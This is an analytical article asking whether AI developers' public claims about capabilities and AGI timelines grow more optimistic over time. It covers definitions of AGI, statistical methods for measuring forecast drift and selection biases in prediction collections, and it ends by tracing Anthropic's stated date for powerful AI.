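# Do AI developers' public claims about capabilities and timelines grow more optimistic over time?

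## What the claims are and what it would mean for them to drift

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often tell the public what their systems can do and when far more capable ones will arrive. Critics have complained for years that these claims are too optimistic. Finding out whether the claims also become more optimistic over time, or after good news, requires a record of who said what and when.

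Five developers supply most of that record: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is led by Dario Amodei; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis; xAI, founded and led by Elon Musk; and Meta, the owner of Facebook, led by Mark Zuckerberg. Most of the claims come from these leaders. Chief scientists also make claims, and may disagree with their peers at other companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer. Companies also publish written forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defines this as AI that matches or exceeds a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting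 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, cites both statements.

Some of the claims are about what AI can do now, and others are about what it will do later. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) quoted in the headline. Early in 2025, *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, published by Axios, collected several forecasts. Hassabis thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Amodei was "relatively confident" that the next two or three years would bring assistants that gradually become better than people at almost everything. Altman had reportedly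 told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI before the end of his new term. Altman also said in those weeks that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, which is a claim about present knowledge that also implies a forecast without a date.

Outsiders can test a claim about the present as soon as they have access to the system, provided everyone agrees on what the words mean. They can't test a forecast until its date arrives, and by then, as Axios remarked, most people will have forgotten it and the speaker can make it again.

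A claim is optimistic here if the speaker expects more capability or expects it sooner, whether or not the speaker welcomes it. A warning can therefore be as optimistic as a sales pitch. In October 2024, Amodei wrote in a hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the technology's risks, and in the same month he predicted models of Nobel-laureate quality within one to two years. His tone was darker, but he still expected equally high capability soon. OpenAI's safety notice about Astra is also optimistic in this sense. The company rated Astra its first model to reach a "critical" level of cyber danger, which amounts to claiming that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

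### What counts as AGI

Most of the forecasts are about AGI, which developers define differently. OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic, and it doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it counts as "most". Hassabis has used a stricter definition, under which AGI is a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A model that did most of the world's office work but could not learn from mistakes it made a week earlier might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Hassabis's.

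Researchers at Google DeepMind have also proposed a graded scale in place of a single threshold. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers placed the systems of around 2024 below all of these, at "Emerging". A forecast of "AGI" that doesn't specify a level could refer to any of them.

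Wording of this sort can move a date by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two questions sound nearly alike. Developers' forecasts usually cover a few years, so even a small fraction of that 69-year gap would hide any real change of mind. Speakers can also mean different stages: when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when ordinary products use it, or when it visibly affects jobs and productivity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

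Definitions can also change inside one company, and OpenAI is the best-documented case. For years, its partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that AGI had been achieved. In April 2026 they published new terms that made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison took to be the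 end of the clause.

Brockman spoke a little over four months later. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer served as a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes a report of these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. Altman had reportedly said much the same days before the launch, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). So within about a week, the president of the company believed it had reached AGI and the chief executive doubted that the word meant much. A declaration in January 2026 would have gone to a panel, but by September there was no panel, and using the word had fewer consequences. Some of the change from Altman's confidence of early 2025 to Brockman's announcement surely reflects a better model, but some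 of it may reflect those reduced consequences.

The charter's definition can still be used to check claims about AGI. Business Standard compared Astra with that definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* and noted that OpenAI had made no formal AGI claim in its launch materials. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores show advances in autonomy, which is half of the charter's definition, but they do not show that the model does most paid work better than the people who now do it.

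A fixed definition of AGI makes it easier to tell whether models have improved or a speaker has redefined the term. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes one that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and adapts psychological tests to score a model on each. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. Other researchers would choose different domains, but a speaker who adopted any such scale could no longer change the definition without others noticing.

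### Biased, drifting, or reacting to news

Every dated forecast has a target date, the calendar date by which the speaker expects the event to happen, and a stated wait, the time from the statement to that date. Suppose a chief executive says every January from 2015 to 2025 that AGI is five years away. Her stated wait stays at five years, while her target date moves from 2020 to 2030. If AGI, by her own unchanging definition, arrives in 2035, all eleven forecasts were too early, the first by fifteen years and the last by five. She has a level bias, meaning that her forecasts are too optimistic on average when compared with the outcomes.

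Yet she never became more optimistic. Her stated wait stayed at five years while her target date slipped by a year every year. If she had received no news, she should have kept the date at 2020 and let the wait shrink. (For the same reason, a speaker who says "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026 is predicting 2030 both times, although the second statement sounds more optimistic.) Hers is a rolling forecast, and real predictions have followed a similar pattern. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in historical predictions of AGI, which tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made, though the finding rests on a small set of predictions.

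Optimism drift is a systematic shift in one speaker's claims towards earlier target dates or stronger capabilities, beyond what new evidence justifies. If an executive gave a target date of 2045 in 2015, 2040 in 2020 and 2032 in 2025, her claims would have become much more optimistic, but also closer to the truth. AI improved over those years, and forecasters with no stake in any developer also moved their dates earlier. Only the part of her shift that the evidence doesn't justify is drift, and that part is difficult to measure separately from the rest.

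An event response is the change in a speaker's claims from just before to just after a particular event, such as a model release. If the executive shortens her predicted wait from five years to three in the week after a successful launch and returns to five by January, her event response is two years, even though her yearly record shows no change. The change may have been a sensible reaction to a surprising result, or enthusiasm from someone with a product to sell. Her quick return to five suggests enthusiasm, though later bad news could also explain it.

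### Events that could have moved the claims

The obvious candidates are the releases and announcements that changed what people thought AI could do.

- November 2022: ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed that a language model could win a mass audience, with 100 million users in two months.
- March 2023: GPT-4 showed that a larger model could handle many professional and academic exams.
- September 2024: o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, showed that a model which works through a problem at length before answering does better at mathematics and code.
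- December 2024: o3, which OpenAI announced months before releasing it, took the same method further, with a large jump on abstract puzzles that earlier language models had mostly failed.
- August 2025: GPT-5 roughly doubled GPT-4's score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and still fell well short of the educated adult.
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, extended the length of work that a model can do alone. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours; the figure for its predecessor of November 2025 was nearly five.
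- Spring 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, reached at least 16 hours on the same measure, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably gauge.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test conditions.

These dates mark when the public learned of a result, but a chief executive has usually known for longer. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, so its leaders had already seen what the model could do when they spoke on launch day, and some of their reaction may have appeared in earlier statements. Releases can also come so close together that nobody can say with much confidence which one changed a speaker's forecast. Four developers released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, and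 on February 5, 2026, OpenAI released a coding model within minutes of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Who relies on the claims

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when the EU negotiated the current one, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year", according to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The National (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said she had relied on statements by industry executives Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A letter from scientists, reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), cites a disclosure by the Commission that names the same three people.

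More than 70 scientists had signed that letter, which asked her to retract the remark, when RTÉ reported on it in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The Commission answered that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that plans should stay flexible. This answer has some force, since uncertainty about AI is a reason for a flexible budget whatever the date, but it abandons the date. It is also hard to say that the date was wrong, because sixteen months after the speech Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, and "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to fit many outcomes. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), written by two of the signatories, points to a more lasting trace of the claim in the AI Continent plan,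 where the Commission anticipates that the next generation of models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms spending most on AI infrastructure often have the most aggressive timelines, so investors cannot treat that spending as independent confirmation of the forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and argues that AGI attracts money because its promises are too distant and vague for anyone to check. That argument fits claims about transformed civilisations better than it fits Anthropic's forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027", which anyone can check when the date arrives if its terms are defined.

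Lead time matters a great deal to governments. In policy wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how long they thought they had before it arrived. An official who knows that a speaker's predicted dates are always about five years too early can add five years. If the error grows from year to year, last year's correction will be too small. If the dates jump at every launch, the official would do better to wait a few months before rewriting the plan.

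## How drift is measured

To choose between these corrections, an official would have to follow one speaker's forecasts in chronological order. In an ordinary linear regression of target dates on statement dates, the slope is the number of years the target date moves for each year that passes. The table gives five possible slopes for a speaker who said 2035 in 2020 and spoke again in 2025.

| Slope | Target date given in 2025 | Stated wait in 2020, then in 2025 | Pattern |
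|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2030 | 15 years, then 5 | The date moves earlier |
| 0 | 2035 | 15 years, then 10 | The date stays fixed |
| 0.4 | 2037 | 15 years, then 12 | The date slips, but the wait still shrinks |
| 1 | 2040 | 15 years, then 15 | Rolling forecast |
| 2 | 2045 | 15 years, then 20 | The date recedes faster than time passes |

The slope of the stated wait is always one less than the slope of the target date, so the wait shrinks whenever the target date's slope is below 1. This happens even at a slope of 0.4, where the speaker has postponed the event by two years.

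Suppose an invented chief executive predicts in January 2020 that AGI will arrive in 2035. In January 2022 she says 2034, in January 2024 she says 2031, and in January 2026 she says 2030. Her average statement date is 2023 and her average target date is 2032.5. Multiplying each statement's distance from 2023 by its target's distance from 2032.5 gives −7.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −7.5, which add up to −18. The squared distances from 2023 are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The slope of target date against statement date is −18 divided by 20, or −0.9, so her predicted date moves almost eleven months earlier each year on average. The wait she predicts shrinks even faster, from 15 years to 4 over the six years.

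Four statements are so few, though, that one answer can change the result. If she had said 2036 instead of 2030 in the last interview, the slope would have been exactly 0, which is the slope for a fixed date, even though all four of her dates would have differed. More interviews help only if the speaker thinks about the question again each time. A leader who gives six interviews in a launch week is probably repeating one opinion.

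Measured drift also depends on how one turns loose wording into a year. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assigned dates to 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They used the midpoint when a prediction gave a range, the year to which a speaker gave a 50% chance, and the median expert's date when a prediction combined several opinions. They left the dates unadjusted for predictions of only partial AI or of superintelligent AI. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because thirty years could be the end of a range or the forecast itself.

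Jessica Taylor's yearly list of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, records a range by its last year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a human was five to twenty years away, and Taylor lists this under 2045. Armstrong and Sotala's rule would make it 2037. Either rule works if the analyst applies it consistently, but a speaker who switches from ranges to single years will seem to have changed her forecast even if she hasn't. The same can happen when she switches from the earliest date she considers possible to the date she expects. Amodei's "as early as 2026" in October 2024 and Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" in March 2025 differ in this way, so they are weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic changed their mind.

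### What a rational forecaster would do

A negative slope means the dates moved earlier. Calling this optimism drift also requires knowing how far they should have moved.

Probability forecasts give a clear standard for measuring drift. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, but already expects to put it at 60% by December, she should say 60% now. Her future figures will go up or down with the news, but their average, over all the news she thinks possible, has to equal today's figure. Probability theorists call such a quantity a martingale. So nobody should be able to use what she already knows, including her past revisions and the date of her company's next launch, to predict whether her next revision will be up or down on average.

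Three upward revisions in a row don't break this rule, because the news may have been good three times. The evidence of drift is stronger if a speaker revises upwards across many launches, or if the size of last year's revision predicts this year's. Even then, all developers are reacting to the same events. If AI progress surprised everyone for a decade, every honest forecaster would revise upwards many times in a row, and only a comparison with other forecasters could distinguish this from drift.

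Drift is also hard to measure because a year without AGI is itself evidence about when AGI will arrive. The strength of that evidence depends on how the forecaster thinks AGI will come about. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions that AI will result from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from predictions that it needs new insights. Grind is like a building project with a completion date. If the building is due in 2030, an empty site in 2026 is no reason to change the date. But an insight could come in any year, so each year without one removes some of the early dates from the forecast.

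In the simplest model of insight, the chance of arrival per year is a constant, h, however long people have already waited. The probability that nothing has arrived after t years is then e^(−ht). This falls to one half when t equals ln 2 divided by h, where ln 2 is about 0.693, so that is the median wait. Next year the calculation is the same and so is the median wait. For a wait of five years, h must be 0.693 divided by 5, or about 13.9% a year. (This is a continuous rate; the chance of an arrival within any given twelve months is slightly lower, 12.9%.)

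So the imaginary executive who said "five years" every January from 2015 to 2025 may have been coherent. She may have believed throughout that AGI depended on a discovery that had a 13.9% chance of happening each year. But her belief can still be tested, because it implies a 50% probability that five years will pass without AGI, 25% for ten years, and about 6% for the twenty years she would have waited if AGI came in 2035. Ten years without AGI would not refute her belief, but they should make her wonder whether the yearly chance was ever that high.

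Suppose she had allowed for that doubt. In 2015 she thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance corresponds to a median wait of 5 years or of 20 years, so her overall median wait is about 9 years. Ten years then pass without AGI, which had a 25% probability under the faster rate and 71% under the slower one. She now gives the faster rate a 26% probability, and her median wait has grown to nearly 14 years. Although she has reasoned correctly, her target date has moved from 2024 to 2038, which is a receding forecast with a slope of about 1.4.

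By the same arithmetic, a speaker who keeps repeating one date can be growing more optimistic. Suppose she says in 2020 that her median date for AGI is 2030, and she assumes a constant chance of about 6.9% a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2025 and she has learned nothing else, her median date should move to 2035, and her probability of AGI by 2030 should fall from 50% to 29%. (This is consistent with the martingale rule. In 2020 she also saw a 29% chance that AGI would arrive by 2025, which would have raised her probability to 100%, and the two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, average 50%.) If she still says 2030, she has doubled the yearly chance to 13.9%, so she has become much more optimistic even though her slope is 0. This calculation doesn't show whether the news of those five years justified the change. It also doesn't apply if she expected from the start that AGI would come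 through steady work with a predictable finish, because then repeating 2030 means her view hasn't changed.

The slope alone is therefore not enough to identify optimism drift. Under either model, only good news justifies a slope below 0. Whether a slope between 0 and 1 is justified depends on the speaker's reasons, which developers' leaders seldom give in enough detail. Drift would be much easier to measure if they stated a probability for the same year every time.

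### Before and after an event

A line fitted over several years would miss enthusiasm that lasts a few weeks. An analyst can detect it by comparing a speaker's claims from equal periods before and after an event, then subtracting the change in a comparison group over the same periods. Suppose an executive moves her date from 2032 to 2029 after a launch in 2025, while outside forecasters move theirs from 2036 to 2034. She moved by three years and they moved by two, so public news leaves one year of her change unexplained. As a percentage of the time remaining, her estimate fell by 43%, from seven years to four, while theirs fell by 18%, from eleven years to nine. Because the choice between years and percentages can decide the result, an analyst should make it before seeing the data.

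If the unexplained part comes from results that only the executive had seen, the outsiders should become as optimistic as she is once those results are public. If they never do, enthusiasm is the better explanation.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used equal periods in this way on 668,063 Reddit posts about AI chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. They had a language model classify each post as positive, neutral or negative towards the model it mentioned, and compared the shares before and after each release. On average, the positive share rose by 3.0 percentage points after Anthropic's releases and the negative share fell by 4.4. OpenAI's averages were close to zero, but they included a backlash when GPT-5 replaced an older model that many users liked, and a recovery with GPT-5.1. An average over launches can hide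 strong reactions in opposite directions. The results also describe users' feelings and don't show whether anyone at the companies changed a forecast. Reddit has thousands of posts around every launch, whereas a chief executive may have made only one dated forecast in the previous three months, or none.

A before-and-after comparison also needs to be tested on dates when nothing relevant happened. In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) measured 175 features of grammar and vocabulary in 451 million headlines and links from news websites, and tested whether each feature's trend changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. They then ran the same test on the dates of earlier models, such as GPT-1 and DeepMind's Gopher, which could hardly have influenced journalists because few people used them and the public had no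 access to Gopher. They discarded 91 features that had seemed to respond to ChatGPT or Copilot but also seemed to respond to these earlier models, which left only 13. Their regressions did not account for the similarity between one day's headlines and the next day's. This omission tends to make chance shifts look significant, so even 13 may be too many.

An analyst of developers' claims could run the same test on a dozen dates far from any launch. If an executive's target date also jumps by two years around those dates, a two-year jump after a launch is not evidence that the launch had an effect.

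### Once the target date has passed

For a predicted event that has happened, the stretch factor is the time it took divided by the time the speaker said it would take. A factor of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a factor above 1 means the event took longer than predicted. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 39 years after the forecast, so the stretch factor is 3.9.

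Multiplying a forecast by the speaker's stretch factor is often more sensible than adding a fixed number of years. Suppose a speaker's ten-year forecasts take thirty years to come true, and her later two-year forecasts take six. Her stretch factor is 3 in both cases, and her error fell from twenty years to four only because she began forecasting nearer events. Adding five years to each forecast would give fifteen and seven years, which are both wrong. If her factor rose from 2 to 4 over a decade of similar claims, she would be growing more optimistic.

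Predictions that haven't come true yet are harder to score. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Sixty-one years later they still aren't, so the factor is at least 3 and rising. Leaving such cases out until they finish makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. Suppose five predictions were each for one year, two came true after two years, and three are still outstanding after four. The two finished ones give an average factor of 2, but counting the others at their present minimum of 4 raises the average to 3.2. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, handles unfinished waits properly.

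Many claims have a deadline but no later event from which to measure a delay, so one can only score them as hits or misses. The score is more informative if the claim includes a probability. One forecaster in Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 2025. None did. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so this forecast scores 0.36, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The forecast wasn't necessarily bad, because 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten. Finding out whether someone is overconfident takes dozens of forecasts. Leaders of AI companies mostly use words such as "probably", which could mean 55% or 90%, so their misses are hard to interpret.

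Scoring claims against outcomes measures level bias, which is how far a speaker's claims are too optimistic or too pessimistic on average. Detecting drift requires comparing the scores of a speaker's early claims with those of later claims that are similarly difficult and look equally far ahead. Claims about the end of the decade can't be scored until then.

### Counting words

Dated forecasts are a small part of what developers publish, but software can analyze all of the text. An analyst could count hedges ("may", "perhaps"), superlatives, or mentions of AGI, and plot the counts by year.

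In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked 75 concepts through 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped variants such as "safe" and "safety", and also read the articles that used the language of ethics. In the website articles, mentions of safety rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, and mentions of risk rose from 45 in 2022 to 386 in 2024. "Ethics" and its variants appeared in 16 of the articles, or 3.8%, compared with 17.2% of the publications. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI replaced the language of ethics with the language of safety and compliance, most of all when it addressed the general public.

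Their study does not measure claims about capability or timing, and its results can't show whether OpenAI became more optimistic. A company may write more about safety because it expects powerful systems soon, because regulators have begun to ask questions, or because it now publishes more overall. The yearly figures are raw counts, so they rise in years with more or longer articles. The corpus also leaves out interviews, podcasts and social media, where Altman and his colleagues make many of their forecasts.

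Wilfley and colleagues found that the word "policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 it mostly meant the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, while by 2024 it mostly meant rules for people and companies. A count of "AGI" could mislead in the same way, because OpenAI's use of that term has also changed. Wilfley and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI had changed the labels on old articles. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, was once tagged "Safety & Alignment" and is now tagged only "Safety". A company's current website is therefore not a reliable record of what it published at the time, and anyone who studies drift should use archived copies.

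*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) measured exaggeration in academic writing, using the abstracts of 17 million journal articles published between 2000 and 2024 in 23 fields. It counted uses of 139 promotional terms, including "novel", "outstanding" and plainer words such as "robust", and divided the count by the length of the abstract. The rate went up in all 23 fields and rose faster from 2023. Business had the highest rate for most of those years, but computer science has now overtaken it.

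Part of the recent rise may come from the use of chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues also counted words that language models overuse, such as "delve", and found that their frequency in computer science more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. In the four scientific fields they examined closely, the abstracts with the most such words contained about 30% more promotional terms than those with the fewest. Chatbots may add promotional language that researchers did not ask for when polishing their abstracts, but researchers who like to exaggerate may also be more likely to use chatbots. The same uncertainty applies to company blog posts published since 2023.

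Few of these 17 million articles come from AI developers, so the study is evidence about the norms of science, not about the claims of five companies. It would be a valuable baseline. If promotional words in a developer's papers doubled while those in computer science as a whole rose by a third, the difference would need an explanation. But such words describe work already done. Researchers can call a method "novel" and "robust" without suggesting that AGI is near, or forecast AGI for next year without using any adjectives.

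Counting hedging words is a weak measure of optimism because it can't show how probable a speaker means "might" or "will" to sound. A speaker who says in 2024 that AGI "might arrive by 2027" and in 2026 that it "will arrive by 2030" has dropped the hedge but moved the date three years later. She could be more or less optimistic than before, depending on the probabilities she had in mind.

### Collections of predictions

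Several people have compiled collections of AI predictions. Using these collections to measure drift would save a lot of work, but the way the predictions were selected is a problem.

Taylor's list, which she calls a "convenience sample", covers twelve predictions about 2025 made from 2023 onwards. By her grading, nine overestimated what would happen. Two of the nine came from heads of AI developers. Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Amodei predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. One of the other three was Taylor's own, which underestimated the progress of language models. She notes a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. The names on her lists also change from year to year, which would be another problem for comparing them.

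AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that selects and grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". Its August 15, 2026 issue contains twelve predictions, of which five are settled, with one hit and four misses. The hit is a prediction by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk, Altman and Amodei have one settled prediction each, all misses. Five cases are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

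The settled claims are also not a random sample, because the boldest forecasts come due first. Musk's claim about 2025 could be proved wrong at the end of that year. The open claims include more cautious ones, such as Hassabis's forecast in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away and LeCun's that human-level AI is about a decade away. Some of these can't be scored until the 2030s, and until then the ledger's hit rate will mostly reflect the people with the shortest timelines.

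Grading involves choices too. The fourth miss is a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that the technology would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. It is graded wrong in the ledger because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is fair evidence that the advice was bad, but it is a poor test of the forecast about deep learning's skill, since software could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals kept hiring them for their other work.

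The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is even more selective. It labels every entry either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", so it excludes predictions that came true, and its hit rate would be zero however skilled the forecasters were. Some entries are hardly predictions. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to get better than human level at the primary human senses, and the archive closed this in 2026 as a failed forecast of AGI. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes under a second "either now or in the near future". The archive lists a target date of 2021 for this, but the quotation doesn't include that date.

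Collecting only failed forecasts can also create the appearance of drift where there is none. A thirty-year forecast made in 1993 could have failed by 2026, but a forecast made in 2017 could have failed by then only if it covered nine years or less. The archive's closed entries fit this pattern. The five made between 1993 and 2005 had an average stated wait of about 20 years, and the six made between 2012 and 2017 had an average of 6. The rule for closing an entry could produce this drop, which looks like growing optimism, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

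Selecting only the most prominent claims has a related effect as the number of forecasters grows. Suppose forecasters' predicted waits are spread evenly between zero and fifty years, and newspapers print only the shortest. That wait will average about four and a half years with ten forecasters and about six months with a hundred. The headlines would become far more optimistic even though the distribution of opinion stayed the same.

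AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has tried to estimate how large such distortions are. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are published more often. People like to say surprising things, and they worry more about an event ten years away than one a century away. Records also tend to omit forecasts that something won't happen. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, one dataset recorded Kurzweil's yes as a prediction and ignored Kapor's no. Surveys should be less affected, because respondents answer whatever the researcher asks. By a "very rough estimate", the median public statement gives a date less than a decade earlier than the median survey answer.

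That comparison would not reveal a bias that statements and surveys share. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that predictions gathered mainly from such people may be decades too early. The forecasters in these collections are also an unusual group. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

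These biases affect the level of measured optimism, and they change the slope only if they vary over time. For example, if journalists became more interested in short timelines after ChatGPT, a collection drawn from the press would drift even if the speakers' own claims stayed the same.

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions and found a cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, which Sarma and colleagues also describe. They also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, but that comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column marking who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", so Kurzweil, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed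 the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

When Armstrong recounted with better categories, the clustering was weaker but still present, with 36% of all the predictions lying 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers who worked specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. This pattern across people could resemble a rolling forecast even if each person named a date once and never changed it, as long as newcomers kept choosing dates the same distance ahead.

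AI Impacts ran a test similar to the slope test on an edited version of this dataset. Its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a prediction and its stated wait. Later forecasters thus gave slightly longer waits, if the waits differed at all, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 1 for target dates. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is under 2%, so the early pioneers may have been more optimistic than their successors. AI Impacts cautions that most of the predictions date from the last decade or two of the dataset and provide little evidence about long-term trends. The dataset also predates ChatGPT by years and mixes academics, futurists and writers. Determining whether Altman or Hassabis has drifted requires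 collecting every dated statement each has made, including the dull ones, and comparing them over time.

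## Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic is the easiest developer to start with because it has put a date in writing and has barely changed what the date refers to. Amodei's definition of powerful AI, from *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, requires Nobel-level ability and weeks of independent work. The model must also be able to do anything on a computer that a remote employee can do, and the company that trained it must be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fifteen months later, Amodei (2026) repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A change in Amodei's date would therefore reflect a change in his forecast, whereas OpenAI's leaders could change their answer by changing what they meant by AGI.

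### How "could" became "expect"

The dates are less clear. In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but warned that it might take much longer. In a February 2025 statement, he said "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". On March 6, 2025, in its submission to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But in the web post announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this forecast to Amodei's essay.

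Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the mismatch in autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Amodei's essay makes a much weaker claim than Anthropic's post attributes to it. The post also turned a possibility in the submission into a forecast by replacing "could" with "expect", dropping "as soon as", and narrowing 2027 to its first months. The submission does make one firmer claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thinks this implies a probability of perhaps 80%.

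Greenblatt also reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as early as Clark and Amodei did, though he thought many others there expected it only somewhat later.

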